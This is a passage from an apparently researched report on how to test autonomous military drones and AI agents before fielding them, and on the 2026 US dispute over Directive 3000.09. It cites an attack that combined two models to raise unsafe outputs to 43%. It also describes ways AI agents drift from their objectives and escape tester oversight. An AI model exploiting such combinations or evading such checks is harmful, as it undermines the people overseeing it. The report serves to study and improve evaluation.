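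Shared software is also a problem in service, where Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. An army that launches 1,000 drones with a failure rate of 1.5% would expect about 15 failures. But it might see none for weeks and then lose hundreds in one morning because the enemy has started using a kind of camouflage net that confuses them all.

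### Ten factors with five settings each

Two hundred successful flights over dry grass at noon are weak evidence that the range drone will work over snow at dusk. Suppose the team lists ten factors that could affect the drone: light, wind, rain, ground cover, smoke, the truck's colour, its angle to the camera, other vehicles, people nearby and radio interference. If each factor has five settings, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Flying each combination once would take about 186 years, and 200 flights would cover about 0.002% of them.

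Real systems face more than ten factors. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of factors. A conventional aircraft flies in the same weather and terrain, but its pilot notices and adjusts. An autonomous system has to make those adjustments itself, so testers have to check them as well.

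These totals overstate the problem in one respect, because a test team does not have to fly every combination, just as a pollster does not have to interview every voter. If the team picked 200 combinations at random, in proportion to how often the army will meet them, the 1.5% bound would apply however many combinations there were. The team could also assume that most faults involve only two factors at once, and choose a few dozen flights that cover every pair of settings.

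Nobody knows the right proportions for a random sample of trial conditions. Sparrow and colleagues expect them to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary, and an adversary can change them. If enemy soldiers learn that a sheet over the cab stops the drone from recognising a truck, they will cover every cab, and a condition that the testers treated as rare will become the usual one. The average failure rate in the trials will then be a poor guide to how often the drone fails in combat.

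The Department of Defense guidebook warns that teams will overestimate what a system can do if they test it only in ideal conditions or simple baseline scenarios. For example, the only vehicles in the range drone's target area are the three scrapped trucks it is meant to attack, so software that attacked the first vehicle-shaped object it detected would have a perfect record.

### Why the gaps between tests matter more for learned software

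Engineers normally fill gaps between tests by interpolation. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne truck and a 30-tonne truck, it will hold a 20-tonne one, because the response of steel beams changes smoothly with load. A component that has learned from examples may not behave this way, because its boundary between "truck" and "not a truck" depends on how training happened to set it. A drone that recognises a truck at noon and at dusk may miss it in mid-afternoon, when the truck's shadow merges with that of a wall.

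The guidebook's example is a driving system that appears to have learned to recognise stop signs but may be stopping for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If so, it would still pass every test with an ordinary stop sign, and more such tests would only increase the testers' misplaced confidence.

Experiments on driving software suggest that this worry is realistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) put eight autopilots through several types of scenario, and all eight failed in at least two of them at the point where the car had to stop being cautious and move ahead. Those were borderline cases, where a sensible tester would look for trouble. But some autopilots also failed in cases that were not among the most critical. These failures were much more common with "end-to-end" autopilots, which learn the driving task as a whole, than with those made of separate modules.

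Testers often concentrate on the hardest cases because they expect a system that handles those to handle easier ones too. That expectation was completely wrong for the worst autopilots. Those autopilots drove cars, and the range drone might behave better, but the army would need evidence that it does.

Even a representative sample goes out of date when the mission changes. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which operators later learned to use against moving vehicles. In that case the operators adapted, but if an army tested drones against trucks in open country and then sent them into a town, the software would have to adapt by itself, and the testers would have to find out whether it could.

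### Evidence about an older version

A trial record is direct evidence only about the version of the software that flew. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to be based on tests of the same version. If the range team changes the recognition software after run 180, only the last 20 runs are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 13.9%. The earlier runs still have some value because much of the software is the same, but the formula does not measure how much.

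Fixing a fault probably makes the drone safer, but it also weakens the trial record, which gives teams an incentive to leave faults unfixed. The team with the most impressive statistics may therefore be the one that stopped making fixes. The X-62A programme, by contrast, kept revising its software between flights.

Zhao and colleagues partly defend the use of older results. If a simple, separate safety monitor prevents most accidents and stays unchanged, the vehicle's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned software improves. They call this a first approximation, because new software makes new mistakes for the monitor to catch. For the range drone, the argument holds fairly well for flying over the boundary, which the geofence prevents, but hardly at all for choosing the wrong truck.

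Some software could also keep learning after it is fielded. The Department of Defense guidebook calls test results for such a system a snapshot. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change its users might barely notice until they needed it to cross a ploughed field. The guidebook also warns that a system that keeps learning from common situations can forget its training for rare but important ones. Freezing the software prevents this, but the frozen version will gradually become outdated as the enemy's vehicles and tactics change.

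### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Some AI systems can change their behaviour without learning in this sense or receiving an update. An AI agent is a program, often built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, using other software, keeping notes between sessions and sometimes delegating work to other agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents to scan military data and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing.

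Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence such testing can justify. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and found that AI agents weaken all of them.

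| Assumption | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of relevant behaviour | The agent builds its own sequence of actions, and a good final answer can hide an unsafe step |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sources to consult while it runs |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent may gain new tools and partner agents after approval |
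| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | A small early variation affects every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent sets its own sub-goals and can drift from the original one |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange messages that no tester wrote or saw |
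| A human operator can act as a control | The agent is hard to understand and can leave little time to intervene |

The zero-failure bound depends directly on two of these assumptions, that trials are independent and that evidence stays valid. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses, which it doesn't mark as guesses. The accumulated guesses change how the agent behaves, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to retest it.

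The assumption about parts and wholes matters for systems such as Scout AI's chain of models. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two AI models each complied with malicious requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who combined the two got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment shows that models that pass separate tests can still be unsafe together, though the 43% figure does not predict how a military system would behave, because the attacker was deliberately exploiting the combination.

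According to the review, the weak point is usually the argument from the test results to a claim about the system in service. A programme can complete every required test and still lack a good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The review finds that narrower claims can be supported if the methods mature, such as a claim that an agent is dependable in one limited role. It sets out ten such claims, covering the first seven assumptions.

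The review does not assess the last assumption, that a human can act as a control. Richard and colleagues give two reasons: testing it would require experiments with human operators, which were outside the practices they reviewed, and nobody can judge whether operators trust a system too much until its normal performance is known. The omission is reasonable for one study, but many promises of human oversight depend on this assumption. The review also relies on public documents and reasoning rather than its own experiments, and classified programmes may do better. A drone with frozen software and no memory between flights would weaken fewer of the assumptions than an agent does.

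### Six takeovers in 200 runs

Suppose the range team completes 200 flights without an accident, and the safety operator takes over six times. The army could truthfully announce an accident-free trial, and the usual bound would put the accident rate below 1.5%. But that is the rate with a safety operator, which the drone will not have in service.

Without the six takeovers, the drone would have had between zero and six accidents in 200 runs, or up to 3%, depending on how many of the takeovers prevented an accident.

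| Takeovers that prevented an accident | Estimated accident rate without the safety operator | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 3% | 5.8% |

The same 200 flights can therefore support an upper bound of 1.5% or nearly 6%, depending on six events that an announcement may not mention.

In service, the drone will still have its ordinary operator, and that person might have caught some of the six problems. If the ordinary operator would have caught four of them in time, the estimate would be 1%. But, as with the patrol boat, the trial cannot show how many that operator would have caught, because the safety operator acted first.

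Good records help prevent assisted successes from being mistaken for autonomous ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a robot that reaches for a mug and misses. A person corrects it by remote control, and the robot then finishes the task on its own. The survey still counts this as an assisted success. It recommends recording which parts of a run were autonomous, what triggered each takeover, and both what the software was proposing to do at the time and what actually happened.

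A falling number of takeovers also does not by itself show that the software has improved. If the safety operator took over five times in the first 100 runs and once in the second 100, the software may be better, but the operator may also have grown used to the drone and become slower to intervene, or the team may have chosen easier conditions. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning a test programme, but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

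### Replaying a takeover

Simulation can help to sort the takeovers that prevented accidents from the needless ones. Waymo, the American driverless-car company, described its method in 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, set out roughly these steps:

1. Take the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover.
2. Run the same version of the software in a simulator, as if the human had not intervened.
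3. Check whether the car's simulated path would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
4. If it would have, replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, and check again.

The last step is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. If the software would have braked for a pedestrian but the human driver took over and kept going, the car behind had no reason to slow down. A simple replay would show that car hitting the back of the Waymo, although its driver would probably have braked in response.

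The data covered 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the driver's seat and 65,000 miles without one. There were 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, some of them very minor, and the replays showed another 29 that would probably have happened without a takeover. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than 60% of the total. But over 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the replay, so assuming that every takeover prevents an accident would have been far too pessimistic for Waymo. Its definition of a takeover, though, included every time automated driving was switched off, for any reason.

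Waymo replayed each event with the software that was running at the time. Using a newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo's engineers had learned from those same events. The range team's results would be misleading in the same way if it fixed the fault behind each takeover, replayed the six cases and announced that the drone now passed all of them.

Schwall and colleagues, who were studying their own company's product with its own models, call the replays "informative, but not definitive". A replay can also show a narrow escape. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) separates simulated crashes from near-crashes by how close the time to collision came to zero. The range team should make a similar distinction, because a takeover was not needless if the drone would otherwise have missed the crew's hut by only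 a metre.

Replay would work well for a drone heading towards the boundary, since the simulator needs little more than speed, wind and the turn radius. Replaying the choice of target is harder, because the simulator also needs images. If the safety operator brings the drone down 300 metres from a truck, the camera never records the last 12 seconds of the approach. The simulator would have to generate those images, and an error in them could reverse the result on whether the software would have changed its decision. Waymo's replays covered only a few seconds, with real data up to the takeover.

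The team might conclude that two of the six takeovers prevented accidents and three were needless, but be unable to tell which the sixth was. It should then give both possible bounds, 3.1% if the sixth was needless and 3.8% if it prevented an accident.

### Evidence from simulation and prior knowledge

People who favour shorter trials can reply that nobody relies on live runs alone. The Department of Defense guidebook says that no single method is enough, and it describes simulations that run faster than real time and examine trillions of scenarios. Simulations also need no safety operator. They therefore make up for some of the weaknesses in the premises about runs, conditions and supervision, provided the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

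That proviso matters because, as the guidebook points out, methods can cover many circumstances only by simplifying, and it treats simulation as a complement to live tests. If the simulated snow reflects light wrongly, a million simulated flights over it will all contain the same error. Live flights are therefore most useful as a check on the simulator. If the simulator correctly predicts the results of 20 varied flights, including the failures, the team has a better reason to believe its predictions for conditions nobody has flown in.

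Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of flights. Zhao and colleagues start from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the drone meets a design target, and then assume the least favourable case that fits it. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the army wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Their formula gives these numbers:

| Confidence before the trials that the drone meets the target | Clean runs needed |
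|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |

A team that starts out 94% sure needs only 215 clean runs, but those runs raise its confidence by just one percentage point. Nearly all of its final confidence comes from whatever made it 94% sure before the trials. For a geofence, that could be a thorough check of a short program, which would justify the starting figure. For learned target recognition, no comparable check exists yet, so 94% might be little more than optimism. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, unjustified assumptions about the starting point can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

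Testers who use simulation or prior knowledge still have to test the version that the army will field. The simulator has to run that version's software, and before testers apply a belief about last year's version to this year's, they have to justify it again.

### Fallible humans and the cost of waiting

Another reply is that human-operated systems also fail, so it is unfair to demand near-perfection from autonomous ones. This is a good objection to an impossible standard, and requiring only that the system do better than humans can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If human crews attack the wrong vehicle on 5% of missions, 59 runs without that error are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the drone makes it less often. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

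But the comparison needs a reliable figure for humans doing the same task in the same conditions. Such figures can be very uncertain when they come from few engagements, as with the Patriot units of 2003, whose crews were already relying on automation. The drone's figure must also describe the drone as it will operate in service. Comparing unaided human crews with a drone that had a safety operator would favour the drone. Even if the average rates are equal, the drones may pose a different danger, because copies of one program are more likely than human crews to make the same mistake at the same time.

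The argument for fielding early is stronger in wartime. At 20 flights a day, 2,995 runs would take about five months, and soldiers might die in that time doing a job the drone could have done. The Department of Defense guidebook lists delay and extra cost among the results of overly burdensome testing.

This reply changes how much risk is worth accepting, but it adds no evidence. Richard and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which judges the test data, from the decision to field, which also takes account of need, cost and time. A commander may have good reasons to field a drone after 20 clean runs, but should know when deciding that the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, even if the other three premises hold.

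The strength of the wartime argument also depends on who suffers when the system fails. An uncrewed supply truck that breaks down on one trip in eight may still save lives, because it has no driver and most failures lose only the cargo. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle one time in eight, the army's haste harms people who had no say in whether the risk was worth taking.

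## Rules on testing before fielding, and the 2026 dispute over them

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons before they are fielded, and many such weapons also need the approval of senior Pentagon officials. The current text dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and some members of Congress tried to write the main requirements into law before the Pentagon could change them.

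### What the tests have to show

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Under the Department of Defense directive, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator for more input. Finally, they must show that it is robust enough to make failures unlikely and to limit the damage from any that occur.

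Testing against an adapting enemy is probably the most demanding part. The three scrapped trucks on the drone range cannot adapt, so a US team testing a similar drone would need people to play the enemy by covering the cabs, parking decoys nearby and jamming the satellite signal.

The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficient". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The evidence must also be proportionate to the harm a mistake could do. Even so, a programme with 20 failure-free runs and one with 2,995 could both claim to meet the requirement, although 20 runs could not rule out a failure rate of 13.9%.

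After the initial operational test, the programme must check that changes to the system have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where it can. It must also look for new "operating states". For example, an update might let the range drone land in a field and wait for a truck to pass. Waiting on the ground is a new state, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of how the drone behaves in it. If the update also lets the drone go straight from waiting to attacking, the Director may require a new operational test of the whole system.

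The tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software to correct unintended behaviour in service. This requirement is sensible, but each quick correction produces a new version that has been through few or no trials.

### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless it is exempt. Before formal development, the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and plans. They verify that the weapon will allow human judgment, that its design and intended use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the programme has a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

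In the review before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By then, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. The programme must also have shown that its training and displays let operators exercise judgment, and it must have a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures.

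Both reviews start again if the algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially from what the officials approved. Sending the range drone into a town would surely count as a substantial change. Retraining its network to recognise the same trucks slightly better might not, even though the earlier flights would then be weaker evidence of how the network performs.

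Outsiders can learn little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a review. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive may not cover all of these projects, because some were at an early stage and some were tools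 rather than weapons. But a programme that has not planned its monitoring will find it hard to pass the second review.

### Weapons that skip the reviews

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
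- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

If the range drone were American, it would need both reviews, because it seeks out and attacks trucks instead of defending something. It would not need either review if its developers removed the autonomous mode and had an operator select every target.

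The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it. The article's reporter adds that enemy tanks count as equipment but usually have people inside. The exemption for air defence has a similar weakness, since it covers the automatic modes of systems like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft with people on board in 2003.

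In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews, with no stated time limit. The separate duty to test still applies, but the waiver removes the point at which senior officials would verify that the testing had taken place. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

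### Human judgment, but not a human in the loop

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official said in a statement to NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's 2023 text contains no such requirement, and its definition of an autonomous weapon allows for systems with no human in the loop.

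The directive does not set the level of supervision for trials either. It covers testing but does not specify who should watch a test, from where, or how they should be able to stop it. It refers programmes to MIL-STD-882E for system safety, so the number of safety operators depends on each programme's own hazard analysis.

Early trials can also take place before any senior review. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which, according to Breaking Defense, includes field experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's stated scope, which includes design, development and testing, but it is consistent with the timing of the reviews. An American flight like the one at Karlskoga, with a drone still at the concept stage, would probably not have needed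 a senior review.

### The order to revise the directive

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.)

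Critics have concentrated on the phrase "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It comes from the memorandum's general policy, not from the order about the directive, but the revision has to be consistent with that policy. Other parts of the policy favour caution, requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies to test them rigorously. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet that definition. An engineer who corrects the software between missions might also meet it, but could not protect people near the target during the first mission.

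The 90 days ended on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from that week, still treated the revision's content as undecided. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest one that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have completed a revision without publishing it.

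### New powers and shorter approvals

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has changed how the Pentagon tests and approves uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo he signed on 29 June, puts one manager in charge of small and medium drones, most drone boats, ground robots and swarm software. It excludes existing major acquisition programmes. The manager directs development and purchasing, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and decides when a system is ready for mass production.

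Common safety standards could help small programmes that would otherwise write their own, and the manager can halt the fielding of any system to the extent the law allows. But the same person has to deliver drones quickly and judge whether they are ready, and the memo tells the rest of the department that "Speed of execution is paramount." Stopping a drone because of weak test results would delay the manager's own programme.

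A second memo, signed on 28 September, concerns weapons that stop enemy drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

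Sharing safety reviews makes sense if the uses are the same. An interceptor that passed its review for a desert base may create a new risk at a base beside a town, where debris would fall on houses. Somebody has to notice that difference and treat it as material, and the memo gives that person a deadline and requires a written explanation for any refusal.

### The case for speed

The administration argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In his September memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. In his June memo, he points out that adversaries together build millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in a speech on 30 September. Reuters' report of the speech, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon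 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, includes an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as a way to protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. Rapid change in AI adds to the pressure to adopt it faster. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after someone writes it.

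The argument against delay is strongest for defence against drones. Soldiers without an interceptor are already in danger, and many of the weapons that protect them are exempt from senior review. The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets near civilians, because delaying it protects some people while endangering others.

There is also little public evidence that the directive slowed the Pentagon down. NSPM-11 does not identify any of the directive's requirements as an unnecessary barrier, and according to the Pentagon, the senior reviews had not applied to any weapon by 2019. However, programmes may have avoided autonomous designs to avoid the reviews, and any resulting delay would not appear in review records. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 policy had left people unsure how to start a review, a problem the 2023 revision was meant to fix.

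The Pentagon has since set a timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in the same speech. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The reported milestones include career fields for robotics and the nomination of a commander, but not a new version of the directive.

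### Gallego's objections

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubts that 90 days is enough time to analyse how changes could endanger US troops, and warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He asks how the new text will prevent such attacks, whether the Pentagon has briefed the allies whose territory these weapons would cross, and whether the group developing them has staff who work on civilian harm.

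His most original argument is about US bases abroad. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict US forces or expel them. This would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by feeding false signals to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Tests against an adapting enemy are the most likely to reveal this weakness. They are also slow, because somebody has to invent the tricks first, so programme managers under time pressure would be tempted to shorten them.

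Gallego wrote before anyone outside the Pentagon could have seen a draft, so he was warning about what a revision might do. He asked for answers by 26 June and told NOTUS the following week that he had not yet received any. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less worried because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could help by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

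### The Coons-Reed bill

Two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced a bill on 8 June that would do some of this. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under continuous and rigorous human oversight. Much of its language on testing and review comes from the directive, but several provisions differ.

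| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Early review | Before formal development, by three senior officials | Before prototyping or formal development, by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Review before fielding | By three senior officials | By the same Under Secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long an approval lasts | No fixed limit; ends if the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
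| Urgent cases | Deputy Secretary may waive the senior reviews | Under Secretary may temporarily waive an updated legal review |

The bill's most important change for field trials is that a senior official would have to check the design and test plans earlier, before a programme built its prototype and therefore before most outdoor flights. The official still would not have to decide who supervises those flights. The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" according to how much danger a failure would pose to people, but it does not specify what a human must do at either level.

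Under one exception, the Secretary of Defense could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object. The comparison would require good evidence of how the weapon performs alone. Trials with a safety operator do not provide that evidence unless someone works out what would have happened without each takeover.

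The bill's exceptions are also broader than the directive's. The bill would not require operators of an exempt weapon to keep a means of switching it off. Its testing duties would not apply either, because they cover only systems under the general policy. The main testing rule for air defence weapons and unmonitored weapons would therefore be the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

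### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists the main provisions:

- **Supervision:** weapons must allow human operators to supervise them and must supply enough monitoring data.
- **Termination:** operators must have ways to intervene or end an engagement, with fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control.
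- **Records:** systems must keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
- **Tests:** the draft sets criteria for verification and testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must ensure that weapons work as expected against adapting enemies.
- **Incidents:** the Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository would add the most to present practice. With a record of why the range drone chose a truck, testers could investigate a takeover without guessing what the software was about to do. If the repository counted takeovers in trials as near misses, it would also preserve the events that announcements tend to leave out. A weapon could meet the supervision clause without anyone supervising it, because the clause only requires that the weapon allow supervision.

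The committee would put the existing reviews into law, which would also prevent the Pentagon from abolishing them by revising a directive. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of 5 June leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the policy and consider many of the same issues.

The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, so support for them was not limited to Democrats. They were still a proposal that summer. NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and Liang wrote in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today* that its path through Congress was uncertain.

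### A smaller test office

The Senate draft would give more work to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Hegseth had already cut. In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, less than half of its previous staff of about 94. His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth's new manager for uncrewed systems, by contrast, is exempt from hiring freezes and staff reductions.

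The effect on tests is hard to judge from outside. The services' agencies run operational tests, so these can continue under a smaller office. However, the office approves the test plans for major programmes and, under the directive, decides when a changed weapon needs more testing. With fewer people, it will probably examine fewer plans closely and notice fewer changes. The Coons-Reed text would also make the Director responsible for AI tools, not only weapons. If the text covered all of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, the office's 46 people would have more than six each.

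### Legal review of new weapons

Many other countries have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Sweden, Australia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding.

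Article 36 does not prescribe a method, a number of tests or a level of human supervision, and states do not have to publish their reviews. A lawyer still needs test results to judge whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. If the range drone cannot distinguish an army truck from an ambulance, it might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, and only testing can show whether it can tell them apart. If a safety operator stopped every doubtful attack in the trials, the lawyer has to ask what the drone would have done by itself.

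Lawyers should therefore be able to meet the ten-day target for American counter-drone reviews when the test report is good. Ten days would not be long enough to have missing tests done, although the period starts only once the required information has arrived.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The talks work by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban.

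In 2019 the states agreed on 11 legally non-binding guiding principles. They repeat the duty to review new weapons, and they make risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment. In 2023 the group of experts that conducts the talks added that states should limit a weapon's targets, operating time and area of operation when necessary, and should train its operators. None of this sets a standard for how much testing is enough or who must be present during a trial.

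Drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" goes beyond the American policy, which requires only judgment. A commander who launches a drone into a well-chosen area has exercised judgment, but may have no control over it once the link fails. The wording may have changed since, as the group was due to meet in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September, before the treaty's review conference that November.

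## Standards proposed for adequate evaluation

Neither the US directive nor the Geneva principles specify how much testing is enough. More detailed standards have come from the Pentagon's test offices, a think tank, a group of researchers and the British defence ministry. These standards cover the data, the conditions, the human operator, and how test results can support claims about the system in service.

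### Binding rules and advice

DoD Manual 5000.101 is the most detailed binding document. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The manual appeared still to be in force in mid-2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed it with no changes in July, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the manual's parent instruction in June.

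The Department of Defense manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples such as pictures marked "truck". It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which includes large language models. The department plans to add both when procedures for testing them mature. The manual would cover the range drone's target recognition but not the language models in Scout AI's demonstration.

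This exclusion leaves some of the newest software with the least guidance, and the Pentagon wants to deploy that software quickly. In an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered a schedule that would let the military deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The memo also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The manual is department policy, so the board could probably waive parts of it.

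The guidebook for developmental testers "is not a directive", according to its statement of scope, so a programme can ignore its methods without breaking a rule, although the guidebook also explains binding policies. Software usually first runs outdoors in developmental trials and experiments, so the binding manual has little influence on many of the earliest flights.

### Data the developer has not seen

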